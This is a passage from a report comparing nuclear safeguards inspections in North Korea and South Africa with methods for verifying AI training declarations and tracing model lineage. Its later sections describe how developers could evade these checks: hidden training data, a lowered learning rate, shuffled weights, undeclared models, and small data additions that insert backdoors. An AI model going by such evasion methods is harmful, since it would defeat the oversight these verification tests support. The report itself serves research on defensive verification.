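The lower American figures were also uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2005* (2005) describes 8–9 kg as a worst case. CIA officials thought it more likely than not that North Korea had separated this much, but the institute considered the basis for that judgement debatable. American agencies also disagreed about how much plutonium the research reactor had supplied. Some estimated another 1–2 kg, while others, like the IAEA, estimated no more than a few hundred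 grams. Albright suggested that published estimates might be too high because nobody wanted to be responsible for an underestimate.

The question was still open in 2008, when North Korea gave American officials about 18,000 pages of operating records. The U.S. Department of State expected them to cover all three of the country's campaigns (*Update on the Six-Party Talks*, 2008), which *North Korea hints at transparency* (Northwest Asian Weekly, 2008) dates to 1990, 2003 and 2005. North Korea was apparently still claiming only one campaign before 1992. It also said it had unloaded the reactor only in 1994 and 2005, but *North Korea's Plutonium Declaration* (Albright, Brannan and Shire, 2008) notes that the IAEA had found evidence of a possible earlier unloading.

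By then North Korea had declared about 30 kg of plutonium. According to the Arms Control Association's *NK Delivers Plutonium Documentation*, Siegfried Hecker, a former head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought experts could establish the total with high confidence if North Korea cooperated. Among other things, they would need to measure the isotopes in the waste, as the agency had wanted to do in 1993.

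### How a declared object can expose an undeclared activity

The inspectors could show that North Korea's declaration was incomplete by analysing material it had declared. They did not have to find the missing plutonium, because the declared samples could not all have come from a single campaign in 1990.

This kind of inference requires a reliable law connecting an object's present state to its history. Radioactive decay is an excellent one because scientists can measure the half-life without help from the declaring party, which cannot change it. The agency's calculation about irradiation was easier to dispute because conditions varied so much within the reactor. Experiments are needed to determine whether a comparable law holds for the weights of an AI model.

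The declaration must also be specific enough for the evidence to contradict it. North Korea declared one campaign, one year and one source of fuel. If it had said only that it had separated some plutonium before 1992, the dates would not have contradicted it. If it had admitted to three campaigns using different fuel but still claimed a total of 90 grams, the ratios might have matched its account even if the total was false. A verifier therefore benefits from getting a detailed declaration before the declaring party learns what the tests can reveal, as happened here.

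The inspectors were also lucky that the additional campaigns had left traces in a declared building. Albright notes that some analysts suspected an earlier pilot plant, though neither inspectors nor intelligence agencies had found one. Samples from the Radiochemical Laboratory might have contained no trace of such a plant.

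## South Africa, 1991 to 1993: checking that an inventory left nothing out

In North Korea, the declared material contradicted the declaration. Inspectors rarely find such a contradiction, and without one they have to decide how much checking would justify calling a declaration complete. The IAEA was working on this problem in South Africa at the same time.

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, and its safeguards agreement came into force on 16 September. Until then, inspectors had regularly visited only a research reactor called Safari-1, a nearby laboratory for radioactive material and the Koeberg power station. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) reports that inspectors never found any weapons work there. But South Africa also had two enrichment plants near Pretoria that no inspection agreement covered. The older, a pilot plant, had made highly enriched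 uranium (HEU) from 1978 to 1989.

South Africa declared its nuclear material on 30 October 1991. The amount of highly enriched uranium (HEU) is still classified, but the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) cites expert estimates of about 800 kg, roughly half of it enriched to 80% or more. The IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, had already asked Director General Hans Blix to verify that the inventory was complete. Weighing and analysing the declared uranium could not show whether any had been left out, so the inspectors needed to know how much the plants had produced.

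### Reconstructing fifteen years of enrichment

An enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235. It splits the incoming uranium into a small enriched stream and a much larger depleted one, called tails. Over the plant's lifetime,

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the tails + losses.

If more uranium-235 went into the plant than inspectors can find in what came out, the operators may have kept back some of the product. Inspectors had kept similar accounts in Iraq, and Baker and colleagues propose such a balance for computing. In South Africa the account went back to the plant's first day, so inspectors could use it to detect missing HEU even if they had no idea where it was.

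The calculation depended on old records. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), South Africa first offered the pilot plant's operating records, but the agency's team considered them insufficient. The team then obtained accounting and operating records for both plants, figures for past imports and movements of nuclear material, and the pilot plant's electricity consumption since 1980. Many of these records went back to the mid-1970s, although safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years.

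In the PNNL conversations, Hooper recalls recreating the plant's operations with hand calculators. The inspectors also had to rule out that someone had recently forged the records. South Africa let them take a few samples abroad, where the FBI and agencies from other countries dated them, partly from the ink, and confirmed that they were genuine. The level of detail also made forgery harder, because a forger hiding a few months of production would have had to alter the feed and product registers, the log of which sections were running and the electricity figures, and keep them all consistent.

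In September 1992 the team reported an "apparent discrepancy" in the uranium-235 balance of each plant, but the agency did not publish the size of either. For the pilot plant, the most likely cause was the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. Stumpf (1995), the head of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, explained that the tails filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched uranium did. Because depleted uranium is worth little, the operators had neither measured it accurately nor mixed the contents of each cylinder so that a small sample would represent the whole.

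Suppose the feed contained 1,000 kg of uranium-235, of which 400 kg went into the product and 600 kg into the tails. A 10% error in measuring the tails would make the balance wrong by 60 kg. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that each South African bomb used about 55 kg of highly enriched uranium, which would contain about 50 kg of uranium-235. An innocent measurement error could therefore be as large as the amount of uranium-235 in a hidden bomb.

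Members of the team made four more visits over the following year. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how they reviewed particular periods of operation and shutdown with South African officials, whose explanations substantially reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy. Some uranium had been lost in chemical reactions specific to the process. In August 1979, for example, the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen that carried it through the plant, and the operators did not withdraw HEU again until July 1981.

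The team also calculated how much HEU the pilot plant could have made. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that the plant could have produced about 60 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year if it had made nothing else. That would be 600 kg over roughly ten years of HEU production, but the institute estimates that the plant actually made about 400 kg enriched above 80%. The 200 kg difference would be enough for three bombs. But the plant had also spent time making less enriched fuel for Safari-1 and Koeberg, and only the day-to-day records could show how much. The team examined many thousands of these records and found that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have made.

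### Two weapons sites that looked innocent

The balance could not show whether South Africa had left a building off its list. To check this, the team visited the main declared plants and several other places, including two that the agency had identified from outside information.

The inspectors visited Building 5000, on an isolated part of the Pelindaba research centre, and found it abandoned except for some radioactive waste and old equipment. South African officials said that a reactor research group had once used it for general experiments with chain reactions. The inspectors also visited Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a corrugated metal building that officials described as a store and workshop. They took environmental samples at both places and reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives at Vastrap.

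This was accurate, because nobody had. But South Africa had dug two shafts there for nuclear tests, one of them 385 metres deep, and Stumpf says that in 1987 it built a corrugated iron shed over one of the shafts. In Building 5000, scientists had briefly set off a controlled chain reaction in bomb uranium to check that their design would work. The inspectors had visited both sites with the government's full cooperation, but their 1992 report did not connect either one to a weapons programme.

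They did suspect there had been one. In the PNNL conversations, Perricos says South Africa had far more HEU than it could have needed to fuel Safari-1. The agency kept its suspicions confidential. As in North Korea, declared material pointed to something the government had not mentioned, though here the clue was the quantity.

South Africa had not broken its agreement by keeping its past bomb programme secret. It had to declare the material and facilities that existed when the agreement came into force, and the last HEU from the bombs had gone back to the Atomic Energy Corporation about ten days earlier. The inventory could therefore be complete even though the government was hiding that some of the uranium had come from bombs.

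### How the disclosure changed the work

On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. It had completed six devices and made the uranium core for a seventh. He invited the IAEA to examine the former programme, but officials had finished destroying most of its classified documents the day before.

The inspectors now had to establish that the programme was over and that all its uranium had returned to peaceful use. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) describes two parallel efforts. About a dozen people worked on the uranium. Kelley, an American weapons engineer then employed by the agency, examined the bomb designs, which inspectors from states without nuclear weapons are not supposed to learn.

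The uranium team compared the Atomic Energy Corporation's records with those of Armscor, the state arms company that had made most of the bombs, and concluded that all the HEU supplied for weapons had come back. The disclosure also allowed a rough cross-check. Seven cores of about 55 kg each would use 385 kg, close to the estimated 400 kg of uranium enriched above 80%. But both figures are estimates from the same outside institute, so their agreement is only weak evidence.

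Other inspectors interviewed staff and compared the serial numbers on surviving bomb parts with the log books kept for each device. They also visited the Circle, where Armscor had made the weapons in a nondescript building about 15 km from Pelindaba. South Africa's list had not included the building, and the agency had not visited it before the disclosure. Workers had removed walls and broken up the concrete floor where they had processed uranium. An Armscor official told the Institute for Science and International Security that they wanted the building clean enough to deny the programme plausibly. Environmental samples might therefore have revealed little even if inspectors had found the building earlier. In July 1993, inspectors watched workers fill the Kalahari shafts with sand and reinforced concrete.

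The inspectors still lacked some information. Nobody had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices, or of how the first bomb was taken apart. South Africa also refused to identify its foreign suppliers. It had been under sanctions during the programme, and the details could have led to the prosecution of people and companies still in South Africa. According to Kelley, this refusal seemed reasonable at the time and did not prevent a resolution. But some of the pilot plant's feed had come from abroad, and the inspectors could not check South Africa's figures for it against the shipping documents.

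### What the agency concluded

In 1992 the IAEA reported that its team had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. A year later, with the discrepancy reduced, the agency said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the pilot plant could have produced. It also reported "no indication" that any usable, sensitive weapons components remained. For natural and depleted uranium, where the records were poor, it said only that there was no sign that "substantial amounts" were unaccounted for.

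These statements do not prove that the inventory was complete, because a balance counts as consistent whenever the gap is within the measurement error. If that error were 30 kg, 20 kg of hidden uranium-235 would not show up. The agency published neither the gap nor the error, so outsiders cannot calculate how much South Africa could have kept back. Still, hiding enough HEU for several bombs would probably have left a noticeable gap, so the check did support the claim of completeness.

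The IAEA General Conference resolution took note of the report and asked South Africa to remain transparent, although Stumpf called the outcome a "positive verdict". The discrepancy at the second enrichment plant, which made low-enriched uranium, was still unexplained. Heinonen (2014), in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, notes that work on the completeness of that plant's declared output continued. According to Kelley, the agency's first broader conclusion for South Africa covered 2010, and analysing some of the HEU waste took until 2012.

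The investigation would now be very difficult to audit. The inspectors burned South Africa's remaining weapons records in the desert so that no one could use them to build a bomb. The agency then lost most of its own daily records of the 1993 visits. Kelley reports that some turned up in 2008 but a file clerk destroyed them the next year.

### What a reluctant government could withhold

The operating records had survived by luck, since the usual requirement to keep records for five years would have let South Africa throw most of them away. Without them, the inspectors could not have reconstructed the plant's output in the same way. North Korea supplied few such records. A former inspector recounts in the PNNL conversations that Iraqi officials moved incriminating documents from place to place to keep them from inspectors. A verifier can reduce this problem by requiring the declaring party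 to keep its records from the start, so that a missing year is itself a violation, but this cannot recover records the party destroyed before accepting the rule.

South Africa also promised access at any time and place, though Stumpf adds the words "within reason". Inspectors in Iraq had even broader legal rights, but only because the country had lost a war, and the same former inspector doubts that any treaty would provide them. Even those rights did not guarantee useful answers. The inspectors had a centrifuge design that their best experts could not understand. Iraq took two years to produce the man who could explain it, and he did so in five minutes. Hooper thinks the inquiry into Iraq's centrifuges, which took about four years, would have taken about four months if the inspectors had met the right people at the start.

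South Africa wanted to be believed, and no agreement can make a government want that. It was trying to end its international isolation and had already given up its bombs, so it gained more from openness than from secrecy. Even so, it waited 18 months to admit to the programme, partly because it feared inspections like those in Iraq. A government with undeclared material could cooperate as fully as South Africa did at every site where it had nothing to hide.

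A verifier could more realistically expect a reluctant government to give physical access to the plants and waste it had declared. The tails would be useful even without good records. Natural uranium always has the same small share of uranium-235, so inspectors can estimate how much the plant removed by measuring how much is left in the tails. But they would have to see all the cylinders. If the government hid some of the tails along with the HEU, or ran a second plant on undeclared ore, inspectors could not detect it from the declared cylinders.

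## An experiment: finding unreported data in a declared training run

For an AI model, the closest equivalent to South Africa's operating records is the training transcript. But a developer could falsify it, for example by leaving out some of the data. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed ways for a verifier to check whether the training described in a transcript produced a model's final weights, and tried them on small language models.

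Choi and colleagues called the problem "proof of training data". It grew out of earlier work on proving who owns a model, where a thief gains little from a forgery that costs more than training a new model. A developer hiding its training data might spend far more than that, so the researchers wanted tests that no feasible amount of computing could defeat.

### Fixing the starting point and the order of the data

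The verifier needs spot checks. Repeating the whole run and comparing the final weights would be the simplest check, but a government that did this for every model would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. The weights also would not match exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in different orders, so small differences build up.

The main experiment used the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. Choi and colleagues trained it from scratch on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. They saved a snapshot every 1,000 steps, which divided the 18,000-step run into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. They also studied Pythia, a family of open models whose makers published the exact order of the training data.

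The rules require the developer to first compute a hash of the dataset, a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if anyone alters the data. The hash then determines both the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character of the declared data therefore changes both, so a false dataset no longer fits the snapshots. Without this rule, a developer could claim that training had started from weights very close to the final ones, or design false data that would steer the model to the same result.

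### The memorization test

A language model briefly does better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measured this with the loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts a passage. For a passage d and a snapshot W,

memorization(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

Held-out text is a part of the dataset that the developer keeps out of training. If the average loss on it is 3.20 and the loss on one passage is 3.12, the memorization of that passage is 0.08. Some passages are simply easier than others, so the verifier looks at how much the value rose during the segment in which the developer says it used the passage:

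rise = memorization(d, Wᵢ) − memorization(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

Here Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the snapshots at the start and end of segment i. If the value was 0.02 at the earlier snapshot, the rise is 0.06.

In the GPT-2 run, memorization of each segment's text was highest on average at the snapshot right after that segment, then gradually faded. A verifier can use this pattern to check the declared order. Suppose the verifier takes 100 passages from a segment and counts those whose memorization rose by more than the median for all the training data. If the segment's declared data is false, about half should exceed that median. If 65 do, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 0.2%.

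The effect was clearer in the larger Pythia models, and in the smallest one it weakened towards the end of training. A sample of 1% of the data was usually enough to see it. The verifier computes losses for four sets of passages, each equal in size to 1% of the data. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as a training update, so the whole test takes about 1.3% of the computing used for training.

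The test exposed several kinds of forgery. A developer could invent snapshots by blending two real ones, so that the weights seem to change smoothly, but the invented snapshots lacked the usual peak in memorization. A developer could also hide data from the early part of a run by replacing that part with the start of another run, but the later snapshots then showed no lasting memorization of the substituted segments.

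### Repeating a segment

The verifier can also repeat the training in a segment, using the declared data in the declared order, and compare its own result, V, with the snapshot the developer reported:

mismatch = distance(V, Wᵢ) / average of distance(V, Wᵢ₋₁) and distance(Wᵢ, Wᵢ₋₁).

The distance is the straight-line distance over all the weights. If both results moved 10 units from the starting snapshot and ended 1 unit apart, the mismatch is 0.1. The verifier can repeat an honest segment several times to learn how much mismatch the hardware produces on its own. A mismatch clearly above that level is evidence of a false transcript.

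Repeating a segment takes much more computing than the memorization test, and the 1.3% figure does not include it. Repeating one of GPT-2's 18 segments takes about 5.6% of the computing for the whole run. More frequent snapshots reduce this share. Pythia has 144, so repeating one of its segments takes about 0.7%.

### Adding data that the transcript leaves out

In the most important experiment on completeness, Choi and colleagues trained on data that the transcript did not mention. They picked one segment at the beginning, middle or end of the GPT-2 run. In one version they added more web text of the kind declared, equal to half the segment's declared data, or roughly 245 million tokens. In another they added code from GitHub equal to 5% of that data, or about 25 million tokens. They ran each version with four random seeds.

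The memorization test showed no difference. The model had trained on all the declared text, so every passage the verifier sampled gave the expected result. The verifier would have needed passages from the unreported text to find it with this test.

Repeating the segment did reveal the addition. The weights at the end of a segment reflect everything the model trained on, declared or not, so training on the declared data alone led to different weights. The reasoning is the same as in South Africa's uranium balance. The opening weights and the declared data should together account for the closing weights, and a gap larger than the measurement error means that something is missing from the account. As with the uranium, the gap does not show what is missing, because a misreported setting or a manual edit to the weights could also produce one.

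In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, the test also worked when the extra text was only 1/32 of the segment's data. So within a single declared run, a verifier can test whether the list of data is complete without knowing what might be missing.

The verifier still has to choose which segments to repeat. In the GPT-2 run, the weights moved unusually far during the altered segment, which would draw the verifier's attention. If a developer adds data to many segments, none of them stands out, but a random choice will probably include one. With 9 of the 18 segments altered, a verifier who repeats three at random has about a 90% chance of picking at least one altered segment. With only one altered, the chance is 17%. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments could escape detection, because it might be too small to stand out and in too few segments to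 be picked at random.

A developer might also hide the unusual movement by skipping some of the declared text to make room for the undeclared text. Memorization can help detect this. A threshold can be set so that a tenth of held-out passages show a smaller rise in memorization. Passages the model has trained on rarely fall below it. If the developer skipped half of a segment, at least 5% of its passages should fall below the threshold. If only 0.5% do, the developer can have skipped at most about 5% of the segment. This estimate worked well on GPT-2 and the larger Pythia models but poorly on the smallest.

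### What the tests miss

Choi and colleagues describe their tests as an opening proposal and do not claim to have proved them secure. The tests can miss small additions of data, so they cannot show that a model never trained on a particular copyrighted book, or that nobody used a little extra data to insert a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave). A developer might also disguise a larger addition by secretly lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Ways of evading the tests that fail on their own might also work when combined.

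Reinforcement learning is another gap. The model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, so the dataset does not exist in advance and nobody can use its hash to fix the starting weights and the data order. This gap matters more now than in 2023 because developers use reinforcement learning heavily in the later training of their leading models.

The verifier also needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's data, code and weights, which are valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on a secure cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) builds on the same idea by having the operator give the entire transcript to a mutually trusted data centre, which repeats parts of the training.

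The experiments do not provide a general value for d, the detection probability, because they covered particular additions to models far smaller than today's, and the added data was not carefully disguised. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) surveyed 28 mechanisms that could help verify limits on AI research and judged that these methods still needed research before they could be used in practice.

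### Estimating the data from the weights alone

A verifier might prefer to work without a transcript, usually by membership inference, which means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular record. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that this method cannot reliably confirm or refute that a developer used the record, particularly for large models. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) attempt the less precise task of estimating the proportions of different kinds of training data.

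The method starts with a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, meaning one trained further on a smaller dataset. It blends the two sets of weights in different proportions to make 15 intermediate models. It then takes sample passages of each candidate type of data and scores how strongly training on them would push the intermediate weights towards those of the fine-tuned model. If sports articles score highly, the fine-tuning data probably contained many of them. In the most accurate version, a small neural network converts these scores into estimates of each type's share of the data.

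Huang and colleagues tested this on BERT and GPT-2, two small, older models, using 40 known mixtures from each of four datasets. On BERT, the estimated shares were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares. On GPT-2, the average error was 10.4 points. For the dataset with ten topics, the GPT-2 estimates were off by 6.4 points, hardly better than guessing equal shares (6.9) and slightly worse than membership inference (5.9).

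The developer has to supply only the two sets of weights, which makes the method attractive for released models. But the verifier must already know the candidate kinds of data and have samples of each. The estimated shares always add up to 100% of the listed kinds, so data of an unlisted kind would not appear in the estimate and could only distort the other shares. The method might therefore expose a false declaration about proportions, but it is a poor way to look for an unexpected source. It also covers only the training between the base model and the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues have not yet tried it on large models, which usually go through several stages of training.

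### Repeating randomly chosen stretches of outsourced training

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the transcript but compares the results of repeated training more sensitively. In its setting, a customer pays a contractor to fine-tune a model and wants to know whether the contractor followed instructions. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and the exact settings. The contractor saves snapshots and publishes a hash of them, so that it cannot change them later. After that, a random draw decides which stretches of the training a committee will repeat.

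The committee compares gradients instead of weights. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change that training would make next. Su and colleagues measured how much honestly computed gradients differ across ten types of chip and set their tolerance accordingly. They then simulated a contractor who nudges a model towards chosen wrong answers while staying just within the verifier's limits.

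On Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, this attack succeeded 86% of the time against a simplified version of the memorization test. When the verifier compared weights, the attack never succeeded if single steps were checked, but always succeeded if stretches of 2,000 steps were checked. When the verifier compared gradients, the attack never succeeded at either length. Choi and colleagues used stretches of 1,000 steps, so their retraining test may be considerably weaker against careful manipulation than against the additions they tried.

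For a run of a million steps, repeating 5% of the training in stretches of 2,000 steps added 14.3% to the total computation. But if a contractor tampers with only one stretch, there is a 95% chance that the committee never checks it. Su and colleagues rely on a deposit, which the contractor loses if caught, to make cheating unprofitable. That may deter a contractor trying to save money, but it would do little to deter a government that badly wants a forbidden model.

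A developer declaring its own training would have to supply the starting model, data, settings and snapshots, which the customer and the contractor supply here. The check would then show whether the sampled stretches matched the declaration. It would reveal nothing about training the developer did on other machines.

### Keeping a record during training

Cryptography can let a verifier check every update without seeing the data. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), existing systems can prove that each update used the data and weights the developer had committed to, and can combine these proofs into one certificate for the whole run. Such a certificate would rule out undeclared data within the run, but the proofs still take a lot of computation to produce. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a system that takes up to a second per update for a model with only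 10 million weights.

They propose a record that takes fewer resources and that a program makes during training. Before each update, the program records fingerprints of the weights, the data and the internal state of the training algorithm. After the update, it records the new weights and state, and only then decides at random whether to repeat the update and compare the results. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, and the fingerprints at the end of one update must match those at the start of the next, so a developer cannot easily insert an extra update or remove one later.

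In the experiments, the program repeated about 1% of updates. If repeating an altered update always exposes it, a developer who alters k updates escapes detection with probability 0.99ᵏ, which is 99% for one update, 37% for 100 and about 5% for 300. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of added text in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. They tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, and keeping the record lengthened training by at most 19% in their main tests.

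Liu and Sharma also say that the statistical approach of Choi and colleagues cannot reliably detect added data. This is true of the memorization test, which is why Choi and colleagues had proposed repeating segments. The bigger advance is that the new record covers every update, so a verifier can use it to check that a particular text was absent. The record includes hashes of short token sequences, and the verifier hashes the text in question and searches for a match. If the record is genuine and there is no match, the developer did not use that text in the run, although it could have used a paraphrase.

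The developer must supply the record and the final weights so that others can check that certain text was absent, and must also disclose the training data if they are to check the full list of what it used. The security argument assumes that the verifier also has the starting weights. The practical version also depends on an obfuscated program that runs on the developer's own machines, and assumes that the developer cannot alter or imitate it. That assumption is hard to rely on if the developer is a state with a capable intelligence service.

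### Models outside the transcript

Suppose the company with four models provides honest transcripts for the three it has declared. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot identify an undisclosed model like the fourth. They compare the protocol to inspections of nuclear launchers under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, and contrast it with the IAEA's monitoring of uranium enrichment.

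The tests could expose the fourth model if the company had used its weights in one of the other three. Under the rules that Choi and colleagues propose, the starting weights must match the hash of the dataset, so a company could not secretly start a declared run from the hidden model. If it switched to the hidden model's weights partway through, the tests should detect the switch. The newer methods are weaker here because Su and colleagues and Huang and colleagues take the starting model as given, and Liu and Sharma make no claims about how the developer obtained the starting weights. A company could secretly train a model on forbidden data, use it as the starting point for a recorded run, and truthfully show that the recorded run contained none of that data.

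A verifier could reduce this problem by also demanding transcripts for the starting model and each of its predecessors, back to random weights. That would give a complete account of each declared model's ancestry, provided the tests worked at every stage. It would not cover a hidden model with no declared descendants.

The hidden model might also have written some of the training text for a declared one. If the company includes that text in its transcript without saying where it came from, the transcript will pass both the memorization and retraining tests, because the declared model did train on the text. The transcript would list all the training data without revealing that a hidden model wrote some of it. To discover the source, a verifier would need other evidence, such as tests of whether one model descends from another.

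If the fourth model has no link to the other three, the verifier has to search outside the transcripts. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of verifying limits on AI research, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best way to find covert projects.

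## Released models that point to a source their makers did not name

If a company builds a declared model from an undeclared one, the declared model's weights may show it. On 30 June 2025, the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights. Four days later, an outside group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper in which it used the model's weights to argue that Huawei had built it from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model that Huawei's competitor Alibaba had published about nine months earlier.

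### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

Qwen2.5-14B uses all its weights for every word. Pangu is a "mixture of experts", which has several versions of some parts of each layer, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one word. A developer can turn a model like Qwen2.5-14B into a mixture of experts by copying its weights into the experts and training further, a shortcut called upcycling. HonestAGI accused Huawei of making Pangu from Qwen2.5-14B this way.

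In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) based the accusation on the attention weights, which control how a model relates words to one another. For each of the four tables of these weights in every layer, they calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely the numbers spread around their average. The standard deviations for one type of table, taken layer by layer, form a curve. Two models with a common origin should have similar curves, and a correlation of 1 means the curves rise and fall together perfectly.

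For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves had also stayed similar in a known case of upcycling, in which Alibaba built a mixture-of-experts model from one of its own smaller models.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). HonestAGI had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei replied that it had followed open-source licences and marked the code it reused, as zhangxinyue reports in *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (2025). This is a reasonable explanation for the notice, since a developer can reuse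 another company's code without using its weights. The paper later disappeared from GitHub, where HonestAGI had posted it, but The Decoder reports in *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* that an archived copy survived.

Some commenters reasonably objected that standard deviations are not enough to show that one model came from another. Each curve contains only one number per layer, and smooth curves can resemble each other by chance. Even within Alibaba's Qwen family, correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so 0.927 was high but not exceptional. Yoon and colleagues did not calculate how often unrelated models would score that high.

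*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later tested the same measure on pairs of models with known histories. The measure's scores for unrelated models overlapped with those for models of different sizes from one series, but it gave high scores to models built from the same base, which is the relationship HonestAGI alleged. Chen and colleagues propose measuring the overall size of the weights in each table instead of their spread, but the two are nearly proportional because weights average close to zero. The main difference is that their measure also includes the tables outside attention, which probably accounts for most of the improvement they report.

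### A stronger test of the same accusation

In August 2025, a separate analysis, *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025), produced much better evidence by comparing the two models' vocabulary tables. A language model's vocabulary table holds a row of numbers for each token. Training starts from random numbers, so which column ends up holding which information is arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect the columns of two separately trained models to correspond.

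Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B have different vocabularies, but they share 101,486 tokens. Using the rows for these tokens, Zhang calculated the rotation that best turns one table into the other. For unrelated models, this rotation should look random. If one model came from the other, it should pair each column of the first table with a single column of the second. Zhang scored how close the rotation came to such a pairing and estimated an upper limit on the probability, p, that unrelated models would score at least as high:

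p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2).

Here c is the score and n is the number of columns. The factor n! is the number of ways to pair the columns, and it corrects for the test picking the best pairing. A perfect match would score n, which is about 5,000 for these models. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 3,862, giving a p-value of 10^−3,222,373.

Zhang warns that rounding errors make the true value much larger than that figure, and that in an unlucky case they could have doubled the score. But even if the true score were half as high, the formula would still give about 10^−790,000, far below Zhang's threshold of 2 × 10^−23 for declaring a match.

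The test also gave the expected results on models with known histories. It detected no link between Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, or between the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. It identified official descendants of Llama and Qwen models, including some that had undergone heavy further training.

Zhang concluded that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights, a result that is hard to reconcile with Huawei's denial. The test is symmetrical and cannot show which model came first, so Zhang relied on the release dates to establish the order.

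Huawei had said that it developed Pangu from scratch. Zhang, an outsider, checked that statement against the model itself and found a source that Huawei had not named, much as inspectors in North Korea found signs of undeclared production in declared plutonium. Zhang could do this only because Alibaba had published that source, Qwen2.5-14B, for anyone to download.

### How to test whether two models share an origin

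A verifier would need to know how often a lineage test is wrong. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test whose false alarm rate can be derived from how training works.

Each layer of a model contains thousands of computing units. If someone shuffles the units and their connections together, the model gives exactly the same answers. The starting weights are random, so each unit's position is arbitrary. Unit 500 in one model should therefore be no more similar to unit 500 in a separately trained model than to any other unit in that layer. But if a developer copies a model and trains it further, the units mostly stay where they were.

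The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units appear in the same order in both models. It gives the probability that two independently initialized models would agree at least as well by chance. This probability is exact under the test's assumptions, whatever data the developers used. A verifier who flags every pair of models with a probability below 1% will wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs, and can choose a stricter threshold.

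Zhu and colleagues tried this test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same structure. It found all 69 related pairs, with probabilities too small for the computer to represent. One of the models, Llemma, came from a Llama 2 model and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as in Llama 2's original training. They also trained two models with the same structure and data but different random starting weights and data order, and the test correctly classified them as unrelated.

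A developer could defeat this version by shuffling the units after copying the model, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version. Each layer has two tables whose units must stay in the same order, because shuffling one without the other would apparently break the model. The second version matches units between the two models twice, once using each table, and checks whether the two pairings agree. If one model came from the other, the pairings should agree no matter how the developer shuffled the units.

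This version has no mathematical guarantee, but it produced false alarms at about the expected rate across the 141 unrelated pairs. It also recognised a model after Zhu and colleagues had replaced one block of a layer and trained the replacement from scratch. They call this a "somewhat strong" adversary, which seems fair, but a government with much to hide could try harder. Zhang suggests that further training with larger updates might defeat the vocabulary test.

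### Testing models through their answers

If a company sells access to a model without publishing the weights, an analyst can examine only the model's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, check whether a suspect model's answers resemble those of a possible parent more than unrelated models' answers do. They tested this on over 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. The method found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct.

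These results are good, but much weaker than those from weights. The method misses at least one derived model in ten, and up to one accusation in ten is false. The share of false accusations would rise if derived models were rarer than in the test collection. A verifier who compared one suspect with 10,000 possible parents, with a 1% false alarm rate per comparison, would get about 100 false alarms. Weight tests can avoid this with an extremely strict threshold, because real matches are so far beyond chance.

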